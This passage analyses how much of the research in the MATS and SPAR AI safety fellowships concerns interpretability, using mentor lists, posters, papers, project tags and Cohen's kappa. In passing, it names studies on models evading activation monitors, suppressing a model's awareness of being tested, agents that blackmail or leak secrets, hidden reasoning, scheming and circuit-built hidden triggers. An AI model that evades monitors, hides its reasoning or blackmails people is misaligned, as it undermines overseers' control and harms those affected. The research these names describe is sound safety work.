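MATS agreed with the critics that interpretability's share was too large. In the winter retrospective, it called mechanistic interpretability "relatively over-represented" and said it intended to reduce the field's share of the next cohort, both when choosing mentors and when allocating fellows. It wanted to increase the shares of evaluations, scalable oversight and control.

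A reader then noticed that the summer 2024 program still had many interpretability mentors and asked whether the change had taken effect. Kidd replied that MATS aimed for 35% of fellows' research to be on interpretability, down from 44%. Oversight and control would rise from 17% to 27%. Evaluations and demonstrations would fall from 18% to 17%, so the plan didn't include the increase in evaluations that MATS had announced. Interpretability would still be the largest area, and Kidd said it continued to attract the most interest from applicants and potential mentors.

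The mentor who had commented on MATS's interpretability category did a separate count using the mentor list. By a fairly narrow definition, 11 of the 39 summer mentors (28%) worked on mechanistic interpretability, compared with the 35% for winter. The mentor thought the drop might not matter much. Nanda pointed out that the number of fellows was a much more important measure than the number of mentors, though harder for outsiders to check.

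Kidd gave the 35% figure as a target before the results were in. It can show what MATS intended for summer 2024, but it doesn't measure what the fellows did.

MATS did publish a comparable breakdown for the next cohort, winter 2024–25, in its report on how it chose mentors. It counted 18 of the 77 fellows (23%) in interpretability, 24 (31%) in oversight and control, 17 (22%) in evaluations, 10 (13%) in agency and 8 (10%) in governance. "Agency" covers agent foundations, cooperative AI and some related work. Interpretability researchers made up 28% of mentor applicants and 18% of the mentors MATS accepted.

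Kidd's 44% and the 23% are both shares of fellows, and MATS published the numbers behind the 23%. The main difficulty in comparing them is that MATS sorted the later fellows by their mentor's track, while Kidd did not say whether he sorted the earlier cohort by mentor or by project. MATS also warned that the tracks were coarse and might not represent each mentor's research perfectly.

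## Estimating the other MATS cohorts from mentor lists and papers

MATS has not published a breakdown of fellows by topic for most of its other cohorts, but outsiders can estimate one from lists of mentors, streams or posters, using papers as a rough check. In summer 2024, probably 28% to 43% of fellows worked on interpretability, depending on the definition and on how many fellows each stream had. For summer 2025, the estimate from a list of posters is 7% to 17% under the narrow definition and 18% to 29% under the broad one. The records for 2022 are too sparse for an estimate.

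### The procedure

The count starts with the mentor list from when the cohort ran. Announcements from the time don't always include one. For example, MATS (2025) named its summer 2025 mentors' organizations but referred readers to its website for the mentors' research agendas, and MATS has since rewritten much of that website.

The next step is to code each stream from its description, using the same two questions about internals and aim as for projects. Some streams are easy to code. In summer 2026, Sharkey, who leads an interpretability stream, wanted projects to be at least informed by stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), a method that splits a network's weights into simpler parts, so his stream goes in both counts. The stream run by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that wants to explain mechanistically how neural networks behave, also goes in both.

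Other descriptions are less clear. Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind offered to supervise projects that test interpretability techniques on safety problems and might include building new safety techniques, so his stream belongs in the broad count but not clearly in the narrow one. Under Neel Nanda's pragmatic approach, which MATS describes on its summer 2026 page, his fellows could belong in both counts, one or neither, so his stream is best coded as a range.

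The last step is to weight the streams by their numbers of fellows. When nobody has published those numbers, the estimate needs an assumption about relative sizes. Let p be the share of streams that work on interpretability, and let r be the average number of fellows in those streams divided by the average in all the others. Then:

share of fellows = pr / (pr + 1 − p)

If r is 1, interpretability's share of fellows equals its share of streams. If a quarter of the streams are in interpretability and they are twice the size of the others, 40% of the fellows are in interpretability.

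### Two cohorts with known answers

Winter 2023–24 is a good test because MATS named 23 mentors and Kidd later classified 44% of the fellows as working on interpretability. Judging by their main research areas, eight to ten of the mentors (35% to 43%) worked on interpretability. This count is rougher than the procedure calls for because it doesn't use the mentors' stream descriptions. It is also uncertain because mentors such as Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, are hard to classify. MATS's page for the cohort lists a paper he wrote with several of the fellows about training models to withstand harmful changes to their activations. The method works on the models' internals, but its purpose is to make them more robust.

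Even the top of that range is slightly below 44%, mostly because Nanda had ten fellows. The other 22 mentors shared 53 fellows, or about 2.4 each. If the other interpretability mentors had that average number, 27 to 32 fellows worked on interpretability in all, which is 43% to 50% of the cohort. The official number, about 28, is near the bottom of that range.

The estimate depends on details that a mentor list may not show. Counting all 30 of Nanda's trainees instead of his ten research fellows would give 57% to 62%. Keeping the ten fellows but using MATS's other figure of 20 mentors would give 47% to 56%.

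The winter 2024–25 cohort is a second test, but only of the weighting, because MATS did the coding itself. Seven of the 38 mentors were in interpretability. If every mentor had taken the same number of fellows, those seven would have had 14 of the 77. They had 18, so r was about 1.35. In winter 2023–24, r was 1.04 if ten mentors count as interpretability researchers and 1.5 if eight do.

Interpretability streams were therefore larger than average in both cohorts. For a cohort with unknown stream sizes, a reasonable range for r is 1 to 1.5. This range is based on only two cohorts, and the true value could easily be outside it if another field has one very large stream.

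### The 2022 cohorts

MATS says it began in late 2021, and it had run three cohorts by the end of winter 2022–23. The alumni profiles on its home page mention Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as mentors for summer 2022, and Hubinger and Nate Soares for the following winter. These profiles favor alumni with notable careers and mention too few mentors to replace a full list.

A mentor's label can be a poor predictor of a fellow's work. Jesse Hoogland was in Hubinger's "Deceptive AI" stream, which a coder going by the name would probably not count as interpretability. But Marius Hobbhahn, who also worked under Hubinger that winter, published several pieces on mechanistic interpretability. In summer 2023, another of Hubinger's fellows, Nina Panickssery, wrote a paper on steering the language model Llama 2 through its activations.

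The rows for all three early cohorts stay blank. LessWrong's *MATS Program*, a page that collects posts about MATS, links to an October 8, 2022 announcement of the winter 2022–23 cohort, which would be the best place to start filling in that row.

### Summer 2024

MATS describes its summer 2024 cohort as having about 90 fellows and 40 mentors. The best list of the mentors is in a slide deck. Kidd, in *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, sorted them into 39 streams, counting pairs who mentored together as one:

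| Field | Streams |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 13 |
| Oversight and control | 8 |
| Evaluations | 8 |
| Governance | 4 |
| Value alignment | 3 |
| Cooperative AI | 2 |
| Provably safe AI | 1 |

Interpretability had 13 of the 39 streams, or 33%. Casper and the mentor who commented on MATS's interpretability category both had a broader focus. Leaving them out gives 11, which is also the commenting mentor's own count. This is a fair narrow count, although it is based on the mentors' reputations rather than each project's aims.

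Thirteen is a minimum for the broad count because mentors in other fields also supervised work on internals. For example, Kidd put Ethan Perez of Anthropic under oversight and control, but Perez and two fellows helped write a paper that used probes on a model's activations to catch people who hide harmful training data in ciphers.

If r is between 1 and 1.5, the narrow share of fellows is 28% to 37% and the broad share is 33% to 43%. Both ranges include Kidd's target of 35%.

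Stream sizes were more equal that summer than in the following winter. MATS says the median fellow shared a mentor with only one other person, which suggests a low r. But the stream that Nanda and Conmy led together was probably larger than most. MATS's list of papers from the cohort includes six pairs of fellows who wrote with Nanda, Conmy or both, and with no other mentor on Kidd's list. If the stream had those 12 fellows and the other streams were average in size, interpretability's share would be 36% under the narrow definition and 41% under the broad one. Some of the 12 may have belonged to a different cohort, so this estimate makes the upper half of each range only a little more likely.

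### Summer 2025

For summer 2025, MATS (2025) provides better evidence than a mentor list: a short description of every research poster, with the names of the fellows, their mentor and their research track. The cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors. MATS put 11 of the 71 posters (15%) in its interpretability track. Of the 88 fellows named on all the posters, 16 were on interpretability posters.

MATS's track and the two-question rule often classify posters differently. Only five of the 11 posters clearly belong in the narrow count. In one of the five, Christina Lu mapped the characters a model can play as directions in its activations and located its usual "Assistant" character among them. Another four posters used model internals mainly as a tool or had unclear aims, so they go only in the broad count. One of these four used steering to stop a model from noticing that it was being tested.

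The remaining two posters don't qualify for either count. Atticus Wang looked for biases in reward models (models that score other models' answers) by building simple programs around language models. The other poster was about how a model decides which of its training datasets a prompt resembles, and its description doesn't mention activations, weights or circuits.

Five posters from other tracks do qualify. MATS listed Benjamin Sturgeon's under evaluations, although Sturgeon used probes and steering to find how a model represents itself. It fits both counts. The other four belong only in the broad count:

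- a test of whether models can learn to evade monitors that read their activations
- a method for confining a capability to chosen parts of a network
- a study of changes in weights as a way to monitor and steer models
- a test of whether a model relies on the reasoning it writes out, which turned up a direction in the model that makes it ignore a step

The narrow count is 6 of the 71 posters (8%), and the broad count is 14 (20%). For fellows, the narrow count is 7 of the 88 named people, and the broad count is 18.

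Ten fellows are missing, even though MATS reported that everyone contributed to the poster session. If they are included, the narrow share is 7% to 17% and the broad share is 18% to 29%, depending on how many of them worked on interpretability. Based on MATS's own track, the share is 16% to 27%. The narrow count is especially uncertain because it relies on descriptions of one or two sentences, and judging three or four cases more generously would raise it by half.

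Nanda's eight fellows made up half of the people named in the interpretability track. Only one of their four posters fits the narrow definition. It is about why training a model on a specific kind of bad behavior can make it misbehave in general.

### The 2026 cohorts

For winter 2026, MATS (2026) counted the posters by category but described them only in groups. Of the 54 posters, 17 (31%) were on interpretability. If these averaged about a fifth more fellows than the other posters, as they did the summer before, 36% of the 87 fellows would have worked on interpretability.

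This category was wider than either definition of interpretability. Several teams built tests or classifiers for chains of thought, which count as interpretability only if they also involve the model's internals. At least three posters fit the narrow definition, including one on a single vector that controls a model's preferences. MATS doesn't give the number of chain-of-thought posters, so there is no way to calculate the narrow or broad count.

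How MATS sorts this work can change interpretability's share a great deal. In summer 2025, MATS put at least five posters about chains of thought under evaluations or oversight and control. Moving them to interpretability would have raised that track from 15% to 23% of the posters.

The application tracks for summer 2026 don't show how much of the cohort worked on interpretability. Applicants chose among empirical research, policy and strategy, technical governance, theory, and compute infrastructure. As in MATS's newer list of tracks, most interpretability streams were in the empirical track, and a few may have been under theory.

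A more detailed list comes from an analysis of fellow selection at MATS (2026). It has no named author and isn't on MATS's main website. The data come from MATS's internal records, including applications, mentors' evaluations of fellows and an alumni survey, and much of the text is advice on how to choose the next cohort, so whoever produced it probably worked for MATS. Remarks about automated tests and a bug "saved to project memory" suggest that an AI coding agent did some of the work.

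The analysis has careless errors, which are a good reason not to rely on its statistical conclusions. It is dated May 10, 2026, and describes the summer program as having just started, although MATS scheduled the start for June. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, one part of the analysis, describes control and oversight streams as strongly averse to applicants with high math scores, but the table beside the text shows a slight preference for them.

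The count of streams is simpler and easier to check. The analysis covers 34 streams in the empirical track and classifies eight of them as interpretability. The Shard stream appears under both interpretability and control, so the clusters add up to 35. The borderline cases the analysis lists are all in the dangerous capabilities cluster, so they don't affect the interpretability count much.

Nanda's stream isn't among the 34 because he chooses his fellows through a separate process. Adding it makes eight or nine interpretability streams out of 35, or 23% to 26%, depending on whether Shard counts as interpretability. These are shares of empirical streams only. If empirical streams had two-thirds of the fellows and were all the same size, interpretability would have 15% to 17% of the cohort, plus any interpretability fellows in the theory track. MATS hasn't said what proportion of fellows were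 in empirical streams.

The streams were not all the same size. If a few fellows in the stream that Anthropic's researchers led chose to work on model internals, they could affect the estimate as much as an entire small interpretability stream.

The autumn 2026 cohort finished too recently for a count of what its fellows did.

| Cohort | Records found | Items coded | Narrow count | Broad count | Main gap |
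|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three rounds, to winter 2022–23 | A few mentors | 0 | – | – | Nearly all the mentors |
| Winter 2023–24 (test) | 23 mentors | 23 | 8 | Up to 10 | Stream descriptions |
| Summer 2024 | 39 streams | 39 | 11 (28–37% of fellows) | 13 or more (33–43%) | Stream sizes |
| Winter 2024–25 (test) | 38 mentors | 38, by MATS | – | 7 by track (23% of fellows) | Individual projects |
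| Summer 2025 | 71 posters | 71 | 6 (7–17% of fellows) | 14 (18–29%) | Ten fellows' projects |
| Winter 2026 | 54 posters, in groups | 54, by MATS | At least 3 | – | Descriptions of each poster |
| Summer 2026 | 35 empirical streams | 35, mostly by the selection analysis | – | 8 or 9 (23–26% of empirical streams) | Other tracks and stream sizes |
| Autumn 2026 | Stream list | 0 | – | – | Projects and number of fellows |

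The broad column uses MATS's interpretability track for winter 2024–25 and the selection analysis's cluster for summer 2026. Neither exactly matches the two-question rule.

### Where mentor lists go wrong

Nanda's stream is the clearest example of how streams differ in size. For winter 2026, Nanda planned on about 32 people for a five-week online phase and about eight for the 12-week in-person program (*Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*). Eight people would be 9% of the 87 fellows. A coder who found only the first number and counted all 32 people as fellows would make the stream four times too big.

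Mentors also change topics. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Erik Jenner were both among Kidd's interpretability mentors in summer 2024. A year later their fellows presented four posters, all in oversight and control. David Lindner, also of Google DeepMind, moved toward interpretability. He was an oversight and control mentor in 2024, but his fellow's 2025 poster was about decoding a model's reasoning from its activations. Joe Benton had posters in three tracks in a single summer.

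A coder who reused the 2024 labels for summer 2025 would wrongly put four posters in interpretability and miss five of the 11 in MATS's interpretability track. The coder's total would still be close, at ten, because these errors nearly cancel out, but they might not in another cohort.

Some mentors on an early list never take a fellow. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, another interpretability mentor from 2024, offered a stream for summer 2026 but dropped out, as did two other mentors. Including him would have added an interpretability stream with no fellows. In summer 2025, only 45 of the 57 mentors appear on the posters. The other 12 may have shared streams or supervised the ten missing fellows, but some may have had no fellows of their own.

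MATS also changes its pages about old cohorts. Its page for summer 2024 reports 40 mentors but shows only 17, lists newer jobs for many of them, and says the list of streams is "coming soon". Kidd put seven of the 17 (41%) under interpretability, compared with 35% of all the individual mentors in his slides. The 17 aren't a random sample, and may be the mentors who stayed in touch with MATS or came back.

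The winter 2024–25 page is no more reliable as a record of a single point in time. It includes an invitation to apply by June 7, although that cohort finished in March 2025. Kidd's slides are more reliable for summer 2024 because they come from one talk.

### Papers as a cross-check

MATS lists papers on its pages for past cohorts and appears to name the fellows separately from the full author list, so it is possible to count both papers and people. The table applies the two-question rule to the abstracts for two cohorts. A fellow counts once under each definition, however many papers they wrote.

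| | Winter 2023–24 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers listed | 19 | 35 |
| Narrow count of papers | 9 (47%) | 15 (43%) |
| Broad count of papers | 11 (58%) | 19 (54%) |
| Fellows named | 32 | 50 |
| Fellows with a narrow paper | 12 (38%) | 21 (42%) |
| Fellows with a broad paper | 20 (63%) | 29 (58%) |

A few abstracts are hard to classify. In one paper from summer 2024, fellows built a hidden trigger out of hand-designed circuits. They deliberately changed a model's internals, but the paper was about security, so the table excludes it. Including it would raise the broad count to 57% of papers.

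For winter 2023–24, Kidd reported 44%, which is between the narrow (38%) and broad (63%) shares of named fellows. This mildly supports using papers, but the range is too wide for a precise estimate. About half of the 63 fellows aren't on any listed paper.

For summer 2024, the narrow share of papers is 43%, while the estimate from the mentor list is 28% to 37% of fellows. The paper share could be higher partly because some interpretability fellows wrote more than one paper. Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask, for example, have two on the list, both about sparse coding. Some kinds of research are also less likely to lead to a paper. Kidd listed four governance streams that summer, a tenth of the total, but none of the 35 papers is mainly about governance. Excluding those streams would by itself raise interpretability's share of streams from 33% to 37%.

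The lists omit even some successful work. MATS mentions a prize-winning paper about debate between AI models in its introduction to the summer 2024 cohort, but leaves it off the list further down the page. Seven of the 50 fellows named for that summer are also named for the previous winter. They may have taken part twice, or MATS may have credited later papers to the wrong cohort.

Recent cohorts look less productive because papers take time to publish. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, another part of the selection analysis, reports that about 76% of alumni whose latest cohort was summer 2024 had a publication, compared with about 59% for summer 2025 and 14%, or roughly 12 people, for winter 2026. A count of papers from the winter 2026 cohort would mostly show which projects were quickest to write up.

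Waiting longer reduces that problem but can bring in papers on work done after the program. One paper on the summer 2024 page, about AI agents that blackmail or leak secrets, cites work from 2025. By then its authors may have been working on something quite different from their summer projects. The dates MATS gives don't help separate early papers from late ones, because 12 of the 19 papers from winter 2023–24 have the same date, August 17, 2026.

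Fellows who stay for the extension have more time to publish. The selection analysis puts some of the summer 2024 alumni in a group labeled 6.1, which is apparently the extension. In that group, 94% had a publication, compared with 62% of the other alumni from that cohort. If interpretability fellows were more likely to get an extension, their topic would be overrepresented among the papers. MATS hasn't published extension offers by topic, so the size of that bias is unknown.

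## Counting a project catalogue, with SPAR as the example

SPAR's spring 2026 catalogue lists 137 projects, each with a title, the mentors' names, a short description and one or more topic tags. Under the two-question rule, 26 projects (19%) belong in the broad count because they examine or change a model's internals. Of those, 10 (7% of the catalogue) also belong in the narrow count because their main aim is to understand those internals. Counting tags instead gives anything from 5% to 18%. These percentages are shares of projects offered, not of fellows.

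### Counting the tags

Nineteen projects have the tag "Mechanistic interpretability". It is the only tag on seven of them, one of two tags on another seven, and one of three on the remaining five. Splitting each project equally among its tags gives mechanistic interpretability 7 × 1 + 7 × ½ + 5 × ⅓, or about 12.2 projects.

Six other projects have the tag "Developmental interpretability". No project has both tags, so adding the two groups doesn't count anything twice.

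| What counts as interpretability | Projects | Share of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic tag, with no other tag | 7 | 5.1% |
| Mechanistic tag, split equally among tags | 12.2 | 8.9% |
| Mechanistic tag | 19 | 13.9% |
| Either interpretability tag, split equally among tags | 15.3 | 11.2% |
| Either interpretability tag | 25 | 18.2% |

SPAR announced the round in December 2025 with 18 mechanistic interpretability projects. The catalogue probably changed afterward. The version with 19 has a notice that fellows would hear that day whether they were accepted, and according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, those decisions were due between February 2 and 6, 2026. Between the announcement and the later catalogue, the number of biosecurity projects also rose from 11 to 13, and the number on the philosophy of AI rose from 7 to 8.

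The announcement doesn't mention developmental interpretability. Its category totals add up to about 166, but SPAR said the round had just over 130 projects, so some projects must be in more than one category. Dividing 18 by 166 would give interpretability's share of the category labels, which is smaller than its share of the projects.

### Where the tags go wrong

Two of the six projects with the developmental tag are unrelated to how structures form inside a model during training. Yogev Bar On of the company Attestable proposed running a model's calculations on whole numbers, so that other people could reproduce its output exactly. Roy Rinberg of Harvard wanted to find out why the same input can produce different probabilities on different machines. Both projects are about checking that an AI system ran as its operator claims. They also have the tags "AI security" and "Other", which suggests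 none of SPAR's tags fit them well.

The mechanistic tag has at least one similar problem. It is applied to Samuel Brown's project "Self-led LLM agents", which is about how AI agents behave when left to act on their own and how their goals change. The project's description doesn't mention activations, weights or circuits.

Four projects have the opposite problem. They clearly work with model internals but have no interpretability tag:

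- Shivam Raval of Harvard proposed looking for steering vectors that control whether a model's written reasoning is faithful.
- Iván Arcuschin Moreno proposed training steering vectors to make models write out more of the factors behind their answers.
- Uzay Macar, a fellow at Anthropic, wanted to interpret models that reason in long lists of numbers instead of readable text.
- Andy Arditi of Northeastern University wanted to train one model to find strange behavior in another, with rewards based on the second model's activations.

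The first three have only the tag "Chain of thought". Of the six projects in the catalogue with that tag, five involve internals, but only one of those five is also tagged as mechanistic interpretability. Counting only the interpretability tags therefore misses most of the work on internals in this area.

Some of the other tags are also odd. SLICE, a project to rebuild language models from specialized parts that are easier to interpret, has the tags "Developmental interpretability" and "Economics of AI", but its description includes no economics. Splitting the project between its tags would count half of it as economics.

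### Correcting the count

The simplest correction is to remove the two projects on reproducible calculations and add the four on internals that have no interpretability tag. This gives 27 projects, or 19.7%. This count assumes that the other 23 interpretability tags are correct.

Applying the two-question rule to all 137 descriptions removes three more projects. One is Brown's. Another is "White-box scheming precursors", from Mia Hopman of Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior. "White-box" normally means that researchers can access a model's internals, but this project measures how likely the model is to produce a scheming response, which is a property of its output. The third is Santiago Aranguri's data attribution project, which aims to find the training examples that caused a behavior. Its description doesn't mention features inside the model.

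The full reading also adds two projects. David Demitri Africa of the UK's AI Security Institute proposed training models to keep their attention patterns consistent. Attention is the part of a language model that determines how much each word draws on the words before it, so this project deliberately changes a specific part of the model's internals. Wen Xing's project is mostly about whether models hide their reasoning because they are deceptive or because they are following instructions, but it also checks whether bad behavior caused by a prompt looks the same inside the model as bad behavior caused by fine-tuning.

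The broad count is therefore 26, or 19.0%. This is one fewer than before, after three removals and two additions.

Some of these decisions are debatable. Attention and Xing's internal comparison could be left out as too far from ordinary interpretability or too small a part of the project, which would lower the broad count to 24. A more generous coder might include Hopman's and Aranguri's projects, as well as one on how self-awareness is implemented in models, one on the causes of introspection, and one that might extend to steering if time allowed. Those five would raise the count to 31. The broad share is thus between 18% and 23%.

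Ten projects fit the narrow definition. Seven are the projects with only the mechanistic tag. They include a study of very small single-layer networks, a new tool for understanding attention, and a project that would use AI agents to describe circuits in plain language. The other three are SLICE, Macar's project on reasoning in numbers, and a project by Aaron Mueller of Boston University, who wanted to train models in a way that shows exactly what the training changed.

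All eight projects tagged only with interpretability fit the narrow definition. This makes sense, because a project that uses internals for another purpose usually has a tag for that purpose, such as "AI control". Counting the projects with only an interpretability tag therefore gives a good quick estimate of the narrow count in this catalogue, missing only two projects. This might not work in another round if mentors used tags differently.

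Several more projects might qualify for the narrow count if their descriptions were fuller. For example, Robert Krzyzanowski's "Encoded Reasoning" would use mechanistic interpretability to study how and why models hide their reasoning. The description doesn't make clear whether understanding the internals is the goal or a means to better monitoring, so the project is only in the broad count. Including it and three similar projects would raise the narrow count to 14, or 10%.

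### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The tags give 25 interpretability projects and the simple correction gives 27. The totals differ by only two, but the classifications differ for six projects. The next table compares the two methods.

| | Interpretability after correction | Not interpretability after correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an interpretability tag | 23 | 2 | 25 |
| Has no interpretability tag | 4 | 108 | 112 |
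| Total | 27 | 110 | 137 |

They agree on 131 of the 137 projects, or 95.6%. High agreement is easy to reach here because most of the projects are obviously about something other than interpretability. A coder who marked every project "not interpretability" without reading any would agree with the tags 82% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this by comparing the agreement with what chance alone would produce:

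κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it matches chance, and negative when it is worse than chance.

To find pₑ, suppose that the tags and the corrected labels were unrelated, but that each still marked the same number of projects as interpretability. Both would say yes to a project with a probability of 25/137 × 27/137, or about 0.036. Both would say no with a probability of 112/137 × 110/137, or about 0.656. Adding these gives 0.692, so:

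κ = (0.956 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692) ≈ 0.86

That is high, but it depends on only a few decisions. Removing Brown's project as well would lower kappa to 0.83. Across all 137 descriptions, 20 projects count as interpretability under both the tags and the full reading, 5 under the tags only, 6 under the reading only, and 106 under neither. Kappa is then about 0.74, although the totals are even closer, at 25 for the tags and 26 for the reading.

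Some of this disagreement comes from differing definitions rather than careless tagging. Aranguri's project, for example, would count as interpretability under Arb Research's wider definition. That difference counts the same in kappa as the mistaken tags on the projects about reproducible calculations.

### What independent coding would require

Both kappas are probably too high as measures of independent agreement, because SPAR prints the tags directly below each description. A reader who has seen the tag "Mechanistic interpretability" is likely to look for a reason to count the project as interpretability, and to pass quickly over an ambiguous project without the tag. The simple correction has this problem by design, since it starts from the tags and changes only the clearest errors. The full reading checks every project against the rule, but the tags were visible and may have influenced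 the close calls.

Kappa also can't measure the reliability of the two-question rule when only one of the two sets of labels follows it. Testing that would require at least two people to apply the rule separately. Somebody else should first remove the tags and the mentors' names, because a coder who recognizes a well-known interpretability researcher may guess the topic without reading the description. Each coder should record answers to both questions for every project before seeing the other's answers. They should calculate kappa before discussing their disagreements and settling on a final list.

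If the discussion leads them to change the rule, they need to test the new version on projects they haven't discussed, because otherwise they would be measuring how well they remember the discussion.

Coding the whole catalogue would be better than coding a sample. A random sample of 30 projects would contain only about six interpretability projects. If two coders disagreed about one of those six, kappa would fall from 1 to 0.89. With all 137 projects, the same disagreement would lower it only to 0.98.

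In December 2026, Garg took a similar approach in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, annotating the public project lists of SPAR, MATS and two other fellowships by research theme. A second person could label the same projects without seeing Garg's themes, which would show how much the results depend on the annotator.

Language models could do this coding cheaply, as they did for Silva and Oduro's conference papers. They would need the same precautions as human coders, plus a few others. Each project should go to the model in a separate request so earlier answers don't influence later ones. The model should also quote the words that show a project involves internals, so a person can check the reason as well as the answer.

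Two runs of one model shouldn't count as two coders. They may agree because they make the same mistakes, so their agreement shows mainly that the model is consistent. Models from different developers are a better choice, though they may also share some errors. People should also code at least part of the catalogue as a check. The catalogue has been public since December 2025, so newer models may have learned some of its tags during training. If so, removing the tags from the page wouldn't fully hide them.

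### The share among technical projects

Many of the 137 projects could never have been about interpretability. Spring 2026 was the first round to include biosecurity, and 47 projects are tagged as governance, policy or AI strategy. The interpretability share can therefore fall from one round to the next simply because SPAR added other subjects. Leaving out the 13 biosecurity projects, for example, raises the broad share from 19% to 21%.

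Calculating interpretability's share of the technical research requires a smaller denominator, and there are two reasonable choices. The first is the 93 projects with at least one technical tag, such as alignment, evaluations, AI control, chain of thought, security or interpretability. Some of these projects are only partly technical, including one on a new constitutional right to protect people's AI agents from tampering, which is tagged "Alignment" and "AI security". The second is the 80 projects that remain after excluding the 13 that also have a governance, policy or strategy tag.

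| | Number | Share of all 137 | Share of 93 with a technical tag | Share of 80 without a governance tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow count | 10 | 7.3% | 10.8% | 12.5% |
| Mechanistic tag | 19 | 13.9% | 20.4% | 23.8% |
| Either interpretability tag | 25 | 18.2% | 26.9% | 31.3% |
| Broad count | 26 | 19.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |

By the broad count, interpretability made up about a fifth of all projects offered and about three-tenths of the technical ones. The share of all projects is the right one for describing SPAR as a whole, while the technical share is more useful for estimating what someone with machine learning skills was likely to find there.

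The technical shares are less certain because their denominator also depends on the tags. But a few doubtful tags on policy projects matter less than errors in the interpretability tags. Reducing the denominator from 93 projects to 80 changes the broad share by less than five percentage points.

### Projects offered, filled and completed

The catalogue dates from before mentors chose their fellows. Mentors could turn down every applicant, so some listed projects may never have started.

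Demand probably varied widely between projects. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that the most popular project in fall 2025 had 249 applications, and it encourages people to consider less competitive projects. If interpretability projects were easier to fill than others, they would make up a larger share of the projects that ran than of the catalogue.

Suppose that 14 of the 137 projects in spring 2026, about a tenth, never started. Interpretability would be 21% of the remaining 123 if none of the 14 were in the broad count, and 10% if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but a catalogue alone isn't enough to rule them out.

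Published figures give a rough idea of how many advertised projects didn't run. SPAR (2025) advertised more than 80 projects for fall 2025, and Kairos later put the number at 80. If 80 projects ran, nearly all of those advertised found fellows. But SPAR described the spring 2026 round as about 50% larger than the fall one. Taken literally, that would mean mentors offered 87 to 91 projects in the fall and up to 11 of them didn't run. All these figures are rounded, and Kairos may have been repeating the number of projects advertised.

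SPAR asks fellows to present their work at a Demo Day at the end of the program and reports that most projects lead to papers or preprints. A list of presentations is therefore the best record of which projects were completed. The spring 2025 list also includes the fellows' names, unlike the spring 2026 catalogue.

### Spring 2025, with names

For its Demo Day on May 11, 2025, SPAR (2025) listed 43 projects without tags or descriptions. Judging by the titles, 15 of them (35%) were on interpretability. Some are easy to recognize, such as "Mech Interp for Robots" and "Understanding Neural Networks with Sparse Autoencoders". The titles alone aren't enough to separate the narrow count from the broad one.

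A 16th project, on gradient routing, probably belongs in the broad count too. Gradient routing controls which parts of a network learn from which training examples, so that a capability ends up in a known place. Including this project raises the share to 37%.

The share of fellows was smaller. The list names 165 different people, 12 of whom worked on more than one project. If each person's time is divided equally among their projects, the 15 interpretability projects had the equivalent of about 44 fellows, or 27%. Including gradient routing raises the share to 29%.

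Two very large projects account for most of the gap between interpretability's share of projects and its share of fellows. One, on value alignment in groups of people and AI systems, had 24 fellows, and the other, on economic risks, had 17. Interpretability projects averaged 3.4 fellows. The other 28 projects averaged 4.5, or 3.3 without the two largest. The typical interpretability project was therefore no smaller than the typical project on other topics, but none was nearly as large as those two.

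The same ratio of project sizes gives a rough estimate for spring 2026. If interpretability projects again had three-quarters as many fellows as other projects, the broad share of fellows would have been about 15%. If all projects were the same size, it would have been 19%, the same as the share of projects. The narrow share would have been 6% to 7%.

Even a Demo Day list may not exactly record finished work. One entry is called "Various mechanistic interpretability projects", which looks like a title from a mentor's original proposal. If SPAR reused proposal titles, a project could have changed topic without a change to its title on the list.

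### The other rounds

The earliest list is from SPAR's first round, in spring 2023. The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (2023), which founded SPAR, published 11 project titles. Three are clearly about model internals. One is on separating sparse features in neural networks, and two are on finding how language models represent truth.

Two other projects are less clear. Erik Jenner supervised a literature review on "abstractions of computations", which led to a comparison of methods for testing explanations of how a network works, so it probably counts. Marius Hobbhahn's project was about finding hidden triggers in small models, and could have involved their internals or only their behavior. The share is between 27% and 45%, with 36% as the best guess. The round was so small that each project changes the share by nine percentage points, and the list of titles doesn't show how many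 fellows each project had.

For fall 2023, SPAR reported 18 projects in the first of two waves, "predominantly in alignment research". That description is too broad to count the interpretability projects, so the fall 2023 entry is blank. The 2024 entries are also blank because those rounds have no comparable project list to code.

The fall 2025 round can't be coded either. SPAR said that more than 30 of the round's 80-odd projects were on policy, a substantially larger share than before. That left less room for interpretability, but these figures don't show how many of the remaining 50 or so projects were about model internals.

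In January 2026, SPAR (2026) expected the spring round to be the only one until the fall. The fall 2026 row also has to stay blank without a list of that round's projects.

| Round | Available record | Interpretability projects | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 11 titles | 3 to 5 | 27–45% |
| Fall 2023 | Number of projects in one wave | – | – |
| 2024 rounds | – | – | – |
| Spring 2025 | 43 titles from Demo Day | 15 or 16 | 35–37% |
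| Fall 2025 | Number of projects | – | – |
| Spring 2026 | 137 descriptions | 26 broad, 10 narrow | 19% broad, 7% narrow |
| Fall 2026 | Expected number of fellows | – | – |

Comparing 35% in spring 2025 with 19% in spring 2026 probably understates the decline, because the earlier figure is based on titles alone. Only about 15 of the 26 projects in the spring 2026 broad count are recognizable as interpretability from their titles. For instance, "Mapping the Belief-Action Gap in AI Agents" uses mechanistic interpretability, but this isn't clear from the title. Judged by titles in both rounds, the share fell from 35% to 11%, because the number of recognizable interpretability projects stayed at about 15 while the total number of projects more than tripled.

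SPAR's wider range of subjects explains part of that fall. Excluding the four spring 2025 titles that were plainly about governance, economics or funding leaves 39 projects, 38% of them on interpretability. In spring 2026, the 15 titles recognizably about interpretability would be 19% of the 80 technical projects without a governance tag. By this measure, interpretability's share fell by about half even among technical projects. This still compares projects presented at the end of one round with projects advertised at the start of another, so some of the difference could come from proposals that never went ahead.

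## Counting small and differently built programs

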